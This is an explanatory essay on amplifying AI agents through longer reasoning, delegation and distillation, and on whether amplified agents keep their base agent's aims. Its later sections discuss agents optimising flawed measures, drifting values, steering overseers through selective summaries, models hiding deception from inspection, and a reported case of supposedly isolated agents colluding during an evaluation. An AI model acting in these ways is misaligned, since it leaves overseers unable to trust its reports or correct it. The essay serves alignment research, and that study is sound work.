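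Some studies also match computation less closely than others. Kim and colleagues describe the computation as equal, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that single agents averaged 7.2 turns, while centralised teams averaged 27.7 and had an overhead of 285%. The large gains they report on financial analysis may therefore come partly from extra computation. They did not test whether a single agent would have done as well with several attempts or one much longer attempt.

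For questions with short answers, voting is the sensible method to try first, because it is simple and teams have at best beaten it by a few points. For research with separate parts, teams have a clearer advantage, and voting is hard to apply because no two reports will be identical. The evidence is weakest for long projects with current models, because almost no one has compared a team with a single agent that had the same total budget and managed its context window well.

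### When time matters more than cost

All these comparisons measure how much computation each method uses. The ranking can change if a user cares more about how long the answer takes. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and has a budget of 20,000 tokens. One long chain of thought takes 200 seconds. Twenty separate attempts of 1,000 tokens take 10 seconds if they all run at once. A debate among ten agents takes at least 20 seconds, because the second round can't begin until the first has finished, and a mixture with four layers takes at least 40 seconds.

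Delegation saves time only on the part of a task that can be divided. If a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90% of it can be split equally among ten copies, the work takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes. With another 10 minutes for writing instructions and combining results, the user waits 29 minutes instead of 100, although the agents together work for 110. If only 30% can be split, the user waits 70 + 3 + 10 = 83 minutes, and extra copies barely help because the other 70 minutes of work must still be done in sequence.

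A team can be the right choice even if it uses more computation and is no more accurate, because it may finish sooner. A comparison at equal tokens leaves out gains such as the time that Moonshot's swarm saved on large tables. Kim and colleagues suggest going further by running several lines of work in parallel and discarding the poor ones later. They did not test this approach, which would use more computation in total but might produce an answer sooner.

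Adding agents does not always shorten the wait, though. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total rose with every increase in team size. Teams in which a coordinator passed work between specialists used about as many tokens as other team designs but took longer. If the specialists have to wait for the coordinator or for each other, some of the work is again done in sequence.

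## Training the base agent to imitate its amplified version

An amplified agent has to do its extra computation for every question, even if it has just answered a similar one. A developer can avoid much of this computation by recording the amplified agent's answers and training a faster model to give them directly. This step is called distillation. Snell compares it to learning a friend's phone number. At first you recall each digit and look for the right button, but after enough practice you can type the number without thinking.

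Suppose the amplified agent uses 100 units of computation per answer and the base agent uses one. Producing 100,000 examples then takes 10 million units. If training takes another 10 million, distillation saves computation after about 200,000 questions, provided that the new model answers as well as the amplified agent.

Distillation also improves the next amplification, because the distilled model can replace the old base agent. A stronger base agent matters because extra computation may not make up for a weak one, as the Hex experiments above showed.

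### Two rounds of the loop

Iterated amplification alternates the two steps. H is the person or program that directs the process, and A is the current base agent:

```
A ← a model with random weights
repeat:
    choose a set of questions
    for each question Q:
        record the answer that Amplify(H, A) gives to Q
    A ← Distill(the recorded questions and answers)
```

Distill trains a model to produce each recorded answer from the question in a single call.

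One of the puzzles Christiano and colleagues used illustrates the loop. A table gives each number from 1 to 64 a successor, and no two numbers share a successor. The task is to find where a number ends up after k steps. Suppose H can look up single steps in the table but has time for only three lookups or questions.

In the first round, A has random weights, so its replies are useless. H can still work out two or three steps by looking them up. Distillation trains A on these answers, so A learns to take two or three steps in one call.

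In the second round, H has to find the number seven steps after 12. H asks A for the number three steps after 12, and A answers 40. H then asks for the number three steps after 40, and A answers 9. H looks up the successor of 9 and returns it. The amplified agent can now handle up to seven steps, and distillation trains A to do the same in one call.

The third round reaches 15 steps and the fifth reaches 63. Without distillation, a question about 63 steps would need 30 more calls after the first, because each call about more than three steps would make two more. After four rounds of distillation, two calls to A are enough. Because the table keeps changing, A can't rely on memorised answers and has to learn a method that works for any table.

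### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero's neural network learns to imitate the search by training on games that the program plays against itself. For each position, the program stores the eventual winner z and the search probabilities π, which depend on how often the search visited each move.

In the two-move example above, the network gave the worse move a prior of 80%, but the search gave that move only 104 of its 1,600 visits. If the network's new target probabilities are proportional to visits, they are 6.5% for the worse move and 93.5% for the better one. If the network learned these targets exactly and used them as priors, another search of 1,600 visits would visit the worse move only about eight times.

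Silver and colleagues trained the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a penalty on large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The squared term is smallest when the value v matches the winner. The rest is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search probabilities π.

The first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. The human games were a fixed target, while AlphaGo Zero's target improved with its network, which Christiano describes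 in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* as chasing a moving target.

Training would end at a fixed point, where the search returns the same probabilities that the network started with. Under the selection rule, if each move's prior equals its share of the visits, the exploration bonus is about the same for every move with many visits, so the scores of these moves can balance only if their values Q are also the same. At a fixed point, the network therefore gives substantial probability only to moves that the search rates as equally good.

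A fixed point can still be bad. If the network gives the worse move a prior of 100% and the better move 0%, the better move gets no bonus, so the search never tries it and returns 100% and 0% again. During training, the program adds random noise to the priors, which helps it escape such points.

Even after the longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 Elo points weaker on its own than with search. A single pass through a network may be unable to reproduce everything that a search can find.

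### Why the real winner matters

Training v to predict the winner z ties its predictions to the real results of games. Suppose instead that v were trained only to match the average value from the search, and that it gave both players a 50% chance in every position. Wherever the search stopped before the end of the game, its average would also be 50%. Training would then leave v unchanged, even though v couldn't distinguish winning positions from losing ones. Using z avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine the winner, whatever the network predicts.

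However, z only records who won when the program played itself, so it gives no information about positions that never come up in those games. This may be why KataGo, which also learned from self-play, misjudged the large rings of stones that adversaries led it to build.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed out that people usually measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without separating its capability from its alignment. They can do this because winning is the whole aim. Someone who trains a system to design public transit has no outcome like winning by which to measure its success.

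### Iterated amplification without a reward

AlphaGo Zero's loop is a form of expert iteration, a 2017 method by Anthony, Tian and Barber. A search algorithm produces better decisions than the network, and the network learns to imitate those decisions. The search needs an external objective, such as winning the game.

In iterated amplification, the network learns the objective from how H divides questions and combines the answers, without anyone writing it down. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the method builds a training signal from scratch by starting with small tasks that a person can do and combining them into larger ones, whereas expert iteration reinforces a signal that already exists.

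Christiano and colleagues tested whether a network could learn this way on five tasks. A hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human and split the questions:

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | Where is x after k steps? | Take half the steps, then half again, and one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of x, if x = f(y, z)? | Ask for the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
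| Sum over a pattern | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Labelled trees | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is x from y? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

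In the shortest-path task, the network could also improve an answer that it had no way to break into parts. To choose the first point, the algorithm compared the network's suggestion with a second suggestion or a random neighbour, and kept the one that was closer by the network's own distance estimates. This resembles a very small tree search more than delegation.

The researchers wanted to call the algorithm as rarely as possible, since in a real application each call would take a person's time. They therefore trained a second network, H′, to imitate how the algorithm split questions and combined answers. H′ then directed the process that produced the training data for the main network, X. They had to keep updating H′ because it had to respond to X's replies, which changed as X learned.

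They ran all the steps in parallel instead of in separate rounds, and used an average of recent versions of X inside the amplified agent to keep training stable. The problem size started at 8 and increased whenever X predicted at least 85% of its targets correctly, up to 64.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the correct final answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps than this ordinary training. It used about twice as much computation per question, because the amplified agent had to produce the answers. But it needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, which would be impractical to collect from people.

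This is good evidence that a network can learn from its own amplified answers without a reward for the final result. But the conditions were very favourable. The algorithm always split the questions sensibly, and it received correct answers to the simplest ones, such as a single lookup in a table. Those answers gave the training a source of reliable information, as the result of the game does in Go. A person who splits up a question about economic policy may have no reliable way to check either the smallest subquestions or the final answer.

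OpenAI planned to use people in later experiments. In 2021, it tried a related method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of a novel, then kept summarising the summaries until it had one for the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could judge the later summaries without reading the book because they had the earlier ones.

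The model matched the quality of human summaries for about 5% of the books. The experiment showed that people could use a model's work on small parts to supervise its work on a larger whole, but it did not carry out the complete loop. A fixed procedure divided the books, and the researchers trained the model partly with a reward based on people's comparisons. The finished system still worked through the whole tree of summaries for each book, so distillation had not replaced the tree with a single call to the model.

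### Whether current systems imitate or follow a reward

Most current reasoning models learn from a separate reward. In the simplest version, which is still close to imitation, the developer has the model write many solutions to a problem with a known answer, keeps the ones with the correct final answer and trains the model on them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the example of STaR, a 2022 method that repeatedly trains a model on its own successful reasoning. The model imitates its own longer thinking, but only when the final answer is correct. This check also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck or through faulty logic.

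The main method behind recent reasoning models is reinforcement learning, which also uses the unsuccessful attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts at one problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The software subtracts the average reward, 0.625, from each and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. Training then makes the first and last attempts more likely and the other two less likely, because even the half-right attempt scored below the group's average.

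Distillation often follows amplification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes long-to-short distillation, in which a smaller or faster model learns to imitate good solutions from a model that reasons at length. The new model only has to reproduce the result, because the original model has already done the exploring and checking.

Some distillation uses no reward. In Snell's context distillation, a single model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets detailed instructions and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. The student gets a short instruction and learns to predict only that answer.

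| Method | What the model learns from | Outside information about what is right |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The search's move probabilities and the winner | The rules of Go |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | The amplified agent's answers | The algorithm's splits and correct answers to the smallest questions |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Example summaries and a reward | People's examples and comparisons |
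| STaR | Its own successful solutions | Known answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A reward for its attempts | Rules that check the final answer |
| Moonshot's trained orchestrator | A reward for the team's results | The measure of success on each task |
| Context distillation | The final answers from its own longer reasoning | The worked examples used to prepare the teacher |

Most of these methods are closer to expert iteration than to the 2018 proposal. The model produces attempts by thinking longer or delegating, but something outside the model determines which ones are good. This works well for mathematics and programming, where developers can check many results automatically. It provides no training signal for the tasks that motivated iterated amplification, because no one can check their final answers.

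A developer can also save the result of long reasoning as a reusable skill instead of a general improvement in the model. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) argues that a reasoning model otherwise works out the procedure for a type of task again in every episode, so the paper's method extracts the procedure once. The evidence covers only two models and four domains, and one of the models did worse on retail tasks afterwards.

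### Recursive models on problems longer than their training examples

A distilled model is most useful if it can handle problems beyond its training examples. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of the examples affects this ability, using nested calculations that keep only the last digit of each result. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7.

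They trained two copies of the same small network on the same worked solutions. One copy saw each solution as a single growing text, while the other, a recursive model, saw each subproblem in its own context. An exact program, rather than an amplified agent, produced the solutions, and both copies learned to predict the next token, without a reward.

On new problems of familiar length, both models were nearly perfect after enough training. They differed greatly on longer ones:

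| Length of the solution, as a multiple of the training limit | One growing text | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Since only the last digit counts, a score of 10% is about what guessing would achieve. The recursive model did well because a long problem consists mostly of subproblems like those it had seen. Its accuracy fell on the longest problems, where some individual contexts were also longer than those in training.

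The model with one growing text could in principle have learned the same method. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can reconstruct the current subproblem from the full text and solve it with only a constant-factor increase in size. But the model also has the rest of the text as input, and a simpler rule that uses it, which they call a shortcut, may fit the training examples equally well. They also prove that if a learned rule for the full text is shorter than the shortest rule based on the current subproblem alone, it will get at least one step from its own training data wrong when given that step without the surrounding text.

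To test whether this happened in practice, they added misleading clues to the training data. In one version, a number that appeared deep inside the solution always equalled the final answer. They then tested the models on problems where it didn't. The model with one growing text gave the misleading number 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see that number when it had to give the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such tests, the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, and the other model never scored above 14.7%.

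The researchers planted the clues, so these tests show that a model will use a shortcut if one is available, but they don't show how often ordinary training data contains one. The length results are more worrying because the model failed without any planted clue.

The findings bear on Christiano and colleagues' choice to use the tree of subquestions only to produce training data, leaving the final network free to solve problems in its own way. They considered this flexibility important because dividing a problem into pieces can take much more work than solving it as a whole. However, the network may learn a method that only works on problems like its training examples. Keeping the recursion requires more calls, but it may be safer if later problems will be longer.

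### What imitation can lose

Small errors can grow from one round to the next. In the puzzle about repeated steps, each answer depends on two answers from the previous round. If errors are independent and each distillation adds a 1% chance of error, A's accuracy after d rounds is 0.99 to the power (2ᵈ − 1). Accuracy falls from 99% after the first round to 97%, 93%, 86% and 73% after the next four.

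Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of this. X was always less accurate than the amplified agent it was imitating, and the amplified agent was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below. They kept training X on every level, so improvement on the easy questions also improved the targets for the hard ones. Freezing each level before starting the next would prevent errors from being corrected this way.

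Imitation can also remove some random errors. In Snell's main test of context distillation, the teacher wrote out its steps and added numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy. The student learned to give the answer directly, and its accuracy rose from 0% to about 95%. The two-point difference may be chance, but a student can plausibly do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, because they give it nothing consistent to learn. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student will learn it too.

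The student used an eighth as many tokens as the teacher, but the task was narrow. When Snell tried the same method on a general model with 11 billion parameters, its accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose only from 1% to 17%. The model kept its ability to follow other instructions, and its score on simple word problems that involved addition rose from 17% to 30%. Both experiments date from 2022, so current models might learn more. Still, a student that answers directly has to do in a few steps what the teacher did over many tokens, which may not be possible for some tasks.

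People can easily overestimate what a student model has learned. Snell also describes experiments in which smaller open models imitated ChatGPT's answers. People rated about 70% of their outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on more of these answers barely improved the models' results on standard tests and made their factual knowledge worse, while starting from a larger base model steadily improved results. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a different, stronger model rather than an amplified version of the students, but the same problem could arise in iterated amplification if the amplified agent used a search engine or a chemistry handbook. The student might then learn the style of a well-researched answer without the facts.

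Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must include both the questions users ask and the subquestions the base agent has to answer in the next round, since the two may be quite different. A model trained only on finished transit plans might write convincing ones but be no help in working out how many people use a particular bus route.

When training uses only final answers, the student never learns to write down the steps that led to them. In the addition experiment, a reader could find a wrong carry in the teacher's working, but the student returned only a number. If that student becomes the next base agent, H has to accept the number, repeat the calculation or ask further questions to check it.

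## Whether an amplified agent keeps the aims of its base

Iterated amplification helps with alignment only if the agent keeps its aims through every round. The argument works like a proof by induction. If the first base agent is aligned and each step preserves alignment, every later agent is aligned too, however capable it becomes.

The question also matters when the model is not trained further. A developer who checks how a model behaves in short conversations, then runs it for days as a team of agents, is assuming that the team will keep the model's aims.

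### Mistakes, drift and wrong measures

Suppose a city asks an amplified agent to redesign its bus routes so that people can get around more easily. The plan can turn out badly for three different reasons:

| Failure | In the bus example | Likely effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A subagent misreads a passenger count, and a busy route loses its buses | Checking and voting remove random mistakes but not consistent ones |
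| Drift in aims | After long deliberation, the agent decides that people should travel less, and plans for that | Drift may grow, because there are more steps at which views can change |
| Optimisation of a wrong measure | The orchestrator asks for more boardings, so the subagents cut direct routes in two and passengers have to change buses | The damage usually grows, because a stronger process finds more ways to raise the measure |

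A bad plan alone does not show whether the cause was a mistake, drifted aims or a wrong measure. If the agent made a mistake, it will change the plan once someone points out the correct passenger count. If its aims have drifted, it will defend the plan. If the measure was wrong, every subagent did its job properly, so repeating the work and taking a vote would only confirm the result.

### Tree search with an imperfect score

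Tree search chooses the move that leads to the best evaluations. In Go this preserves the aim, because winning is all anyone wants from the program. Christiano held that using the same search for a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought this was because the search maximises whatever function it receives, and maximising an imperfect function strongly enough leads away from what people want.

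This can happen even if the base agent almost always behaves well. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans the agent thinks of is harmful but gets a higher score than any harmless plan because of a flaw in the value function. An agent that carries out its first idea does harm 0.1% of the time. If it picks the highest-scoring of ten independent plans, it does harm about 1% of the time. With 5,000 plans, the figure is 99.3% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

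The scoring was flawed before amplification, but this hardly mattered while the agent acted on its first idea. KataGo's errors became serious when an opponent steered the game towards them. In this case no opponent is needed, because picking the highest-scoring of thousands of ideas tends to select ones that were scored too high by mistake.

### Longer thought and changing views

Christiano was more hopeful about longer thought. If the base agent already "wants" to be aligned in some sense, extra time may make it both smarter and more aligned. In the bus example, an agent that wants to help could use the time to realise that boardings are a poor measure of how easily people get around, which a search with a fixed score can't do.

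People who think about something for a long time often change their views, and not always for good reasons. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his position, Alex Zhu considers an assistant that leads its user to an extreme conclusion, such as that they should join a terrorist group, even though the user would approve of every step in the assistant's reasoning. This could happen because ordinary standards of good reasoning leave many choices open, and a long series of such choices can end almost anywhere.

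Zhu calls the problem potentially severe but not fatal to the approach. A very capable human assistant could have the same effect, and people who reason more carefully are harder to lead astray. He also suggests that some people may have passed a threshold of rationality, beyond which they would reach only correct conclusions if they thought for long enough and nobody tried to mislead them. This is a hypothesis, like Cotra's threshold of general capability, and he doesn't claim to have evidence for it.

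Stuart Armstrong gives reasons to doubt that an amplified agent keeps the aims of its base in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). People's values are incomplete and contradict one another, so someone who thinks for long enough has to fill the gaps and settle the contradictions. The result may depend on what they happen to think of at the time. A person could lose a value they care about because they did not recall it when deciding.

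This kind of drift is hard to distinguish from learning, since people often want their views to change when they find better arguments. In a response to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Christiano agreed that researchers need to understand deliberation better before they can be confident in any alignment scheme.

Asking the same agent a question several times is a partial test. If ten attempts reach ten incompatible conclusions, at most one is right, and more thinking time has not settled the question. If all ten agree, they may still share a bias.

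### Whether models become less consistent as they reason

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of consistency. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. They then divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

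They found that this share increased with the length of the reasoning, and concluded that capable AI systems working on hard tasks are more likely to fail in inconsistent ways than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. However, the result depends on what made the reasoning longer:

| Comparison | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|
| Questions on which the model reasons for longer, compared with other questions | Higher |
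| The longer half of the attempts at one question, compared with the shorter half | Higher, at similar accuracy |
| A larger reasoning budget, compared with a smaller one | Slightly lower for every model except Claude Sonnet 4 |
| The average of several answers, compared with one answer | Lower |

Like the data on how long chess players choose to think, the first comparison mixes the effect of length with that of question difficulty. The second removes differences in difficulty between questions, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that on many questions, only one or two answers may have a short plausible justification, while a long chain of reasoning can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering.

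Amplification means deliberately spending more computation, so the last two comparisons are the relevant ones. They suggest that amplification makes models slightly more consistent, the opposite of the paper's main finding. But the effect of the reasoning budget was small, and the researchers could not say what caused it because the developers have not published how these budgets work.

The measure also has a more basic limit. A high share of variance is no reassurance if the total error is tiny, as RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. If a model gives the right answer 99% of the time and the same harmful answer 1% of the time, variance accounts for 99% of its error when error is measured by squared differences, one of the versions the researchers used. More generally, if a model makes only one kind of error, with probability e, the share is 1 − e.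 A model that improves from 20% wrong to 1% wrong on such a question therefore goes from 80% "incoherent" to 99%, although its behaviour has become more predictable.

This can't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, since their accuracy was similar. But it makes the measure a poor guide to how a more capable model would fail. In a reply to RobertM, the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment.

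Most of the tasks had known right answers, so inconsistency on them reflects mistakes rather than changing aims. The questions about AI safety come closer to measuring aims, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one about disconnection nearly every time. But such answers show only what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do.

In the experiment with o4-mini, averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of a single answer's and left the bias unchanged. If an answer has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.7, the average of ten answers has an error of 0.37, more than four fifths of it from bias. Averaging or voting can therefore remove erratic behaviour, but if the base agent has a consistent unwanted tendency, the amplified agent will show it more reliably.

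Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's failure to follow its training objective and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. They worry that error from a poorly chosen objective would come to dominate as models become more capable. They believed their own tasks were well specified, so their experiments did not test this.

### Good workers in a system that nobody understands

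Delegation relies on each copy acting as the base agent would. But a copy that has read only its own instruction knows less than an agent that knows the whole task. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that has to drive someone to an important meeting and might run over a pigeon on the way. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the pigeon is one of thousands in the city or the last male of its species. Giving every copy all the relevant context would solve this problem but defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

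Aligned agents can also create a bad objective together. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does so by counting each view three times. Neither group meant to deceive anyone, and the second did what it was asked.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection. He started from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The whole system can hold a conversation in Chinese, although the man understands none of it. Yudkowsky argued that if a system can understand something its parts do not, it can also have aims its parts do not.

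Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom knows the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, an agent's good intentions can affect only what the agent understands. If kind and honest people operated the parts of a Turing machine, their kindness would not influence what the machine computes. Even if they were free to write a different symbol when they disapproved, they would not know when to do it.

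The proof that limited workers can carry out any computation shows how an amplified agent could lose the aims of its base. A worker who has to find out which symbol is in cell 40 after step 1,000 can't tell whether the machine the team is simulating is designing a vaccine or a weapon. The team can carry out any computation because no worker has to understand the result, but workers who don't understand the result can't object to it.

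Yudkowsky also thought that a team of workers who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day could not safely invent Hessian-free optimisation, a training method for neural networks that depends on calculus. He did not see how they could invent it unless they were blindly running an algorithm more intelligent than themselves. In that case, the algorithm's aims would matter instead of the workers'.

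### What Christiano conceded and what he disputed

Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, and that aligned agents could carry out a computation with bad aims, which would put researchers "back to square one". But he argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as training a system to raise its score on a flawed measure, rather than appearing by itself. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

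Amplification preserves alignment only if every gain in capability comes without harmful optimisation, and someone has to show this for each way of combining agents. Christiano thought the disagreement was mainly about how far people can divide difficult thinking, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

The experiments described above have not settled it. They measured accuracy and cost, not whether the workers' aims carried over to the whole process.

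Zhu raises a related worry about long chains of delegation. If each agent passes on the user's intention correctly 99% of the time, and nobody corrects distortions, the intention survives 100 handovers only 37% of the time. Zhu explains that Christiano's approach therefore aims for agents that are not only aligned but also very cautious about whether they are really helping, and that check with their overseer when unsure. Christiano calls this corrigibility, which includes keeping people in control and accepting correction.

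If every agent in the chain also has a 20% chance of noticing and correcting an earlier distortion, the intention is intact about 95% of the time, however long the chain becomes. This assumes that agents keep their ability to notice distortions. Christiano expected them to, because an agent that is somewhat corrigible would want to become more corrigible.

Yudkowsky doubted this too. He thought that deferring to others is an unnatural way for a capable reasoner to think, and that it would tend to break down as the reasoner became more intelligent. He compared it to training a system to keep believing that 51 is prime while it gets better at mathematics. Neither man had a proof, and Zhu lists a formal account of corrigibility among the agenda's main open problems.

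### How exact the copy has to be

The two also discussed distillation. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person. This part of the proposal interested him most because it would avoid a common problem with rewards. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out phone signals. A reward for solving the cube leaves such extras undetected, but a perfect imitation of an honest programmer would not add them.

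Any real imitation of a person would be imperfect, and Yudkowsky argued that its safety depends on how it differs from the person. A slightly less intelligent but otherwise exact copy would probably be safe, but a copy that only seems human to other people could differ in any way that people can't detect. He also thought that an AI system able to imitate people this closely would be powerful and dangerous, so developers would need a way to align it before using it.

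Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He relied on two other methods. In the first, informed oversight, a stronger agent examines the weaker agent's actions and the reasoning behind them. The second is to search for situations in which an agent would behave especially badly, or for evidence that there are none. He said he would consider his approach largely doomed if someone convinced him that either method was impossible.

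In a later exchange, Christiano compared what he hoped for to a cryptographic library, which takes a lot of work to build but can then resist faster computers through larger security settings, with little extra work. He put the chance that alignment was a problem of this kind at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at less than one in ten.

### Groups of agents

If Yudkowsky's objection is right, a group can behave badly even if each member behaves well alone. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks alone and in a team, and compare how often the single model and the team broke a rule or pursued something the user had not asked for. The comparisons of teams at equal cost don't test this, because they recorded success, tokens and errors. A team may get fewer tasks right because it is less capable, even if its aims are the same.

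In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together during an evaluation. Designers who rely on copies of an agent to check each other therefore have to verify that the copies are isolated. Even isolated copies of one model are likely to share its biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

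### Aligned on which tasks, and with how much power?

Armstrong thought that "preserving alignment" was the wrong requirement, because whether an agent is aligned depends on what it can do. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages. If it could also influence who sends them, it might reduce spam in ways that nobody wants.

He made the point more precise by writing T for the tasks an agent attempts and P for the policies it can choose from. If an agent is aligned on T using P, it may be possible to ensure that its successor is too. But amplification is supposed to produce a successor that can do harder tasks, T′, with more policies to choose from, P′, and alignment on T using P is little evidence of alignment on T′ using P′.

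Christiano later said that he used "aligned" in a stronger sense. An aligned agent must act well and also judge its successors in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge the agents after them. Armstrong accepted that alignment in this sense would carry over from one round to the next, but found it much less intuitive that a person or a simple first agent could have it. He expected that most definitions able to survive many rounds would either be too narrow or already contain everything people value. In the second case, the difficult work would have to be finished before amplification began.

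Armstrong also worried about the person who directs the process. After many rounds, that person can't follow the details and has to rely on the agents' summaries and predictions. The agents could then lead the person to almost any decision by choosing what to mention and how to phrase it, without writing anything false. A bias that all the agents share would have the same effect, even if they didn't conspire.

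Training can create this problem without anyone intending it. In one of Armstrong's examples, the person asks several agents for a plan and stops when one produces a plan the person likes. Distillation then favours agents that quickly produce plans the person will accept.

Suppose that 10% of the plans are bad but persuasive, and that the person accepts 80% of these but only 40% of the good ones. Bad plans then make up 18% of the accepted plans. If each new agent learns to produce plans in the same proportions as those accepted in the previous round, the share rises to 31% after the second round, 47% after the third and 64% after the fourth. The person's standards never change, and no agent starts out with the aim of manipulating anyone. The process optimises the wrong measure, the person's acceptance, though the result may look like drift to someone who sees only the first and last agents.

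The example applies only if the process selects answers that people like. The problem would not arise in the same way if the new agent learned from every answer the amplified agent gave. Armstrong said he could easily patch the failures he had described, but that patching holes until nobody can find another is a bad way to make a system safe. He was more positive about a modest version, in which people stop after a limited number of rounds and use the improved agents to help study alignment. That version has to preserve aims through far fewer steps.

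### Imitating people or seeking their approval

Two years later, Evan Hubinger compared several forms of amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. For each one, he separated two questions. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces such a model or one that only appears to pursue the objective.

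In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answers that a person with access to the model would give. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the result is HCH, a tree of people in which each person can consult the people below them. Hubinger considered this promising for outer alignment because HCH consists entirely of people, whom developers can choose and train. Problems could still arise if the people followed a bad policy, or if arguments spread through the tree because they were persuasive rather than true.

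In approval-based amplification, the model learns to give answers that the person and the model's copies rate highly. This could make it more capable, since people often recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. But the tree of people in the limit now also includes models at every level, each trying to win the approval of the people and models below it. Hubinger thought it would be very hard to guarantee that such a tree was aligned, because the models might learn to produce convincing but bad answers.

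Inner alignment was uncertain in both cases. One proposal was to have the amplified agent inspect the model periodically during training. The inspector would be at least as capable as anything the model had been trained to imitate, but the model could still become more capable than what it imitated by finding more efficient ways to do the same work. Hiding deception might also be easier than detecting it. A second proposal was to train the model directly to pass the inspection. This might prevent deception from developing, but it might also teach the model to pass without being safe.

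Hubinger's judgements rest on argument rather than experiments and concern idealised versions of each method. The distinction is still useful for current systems. Most reasoning models and Moonshot's trained orchestrator learn from a reward, so Hubinger's case for imitation, which depends on a limit made up of people, does not apply to them. However, a reward from rules that check a final answer leaves less room for persuasion than a person's approval does.
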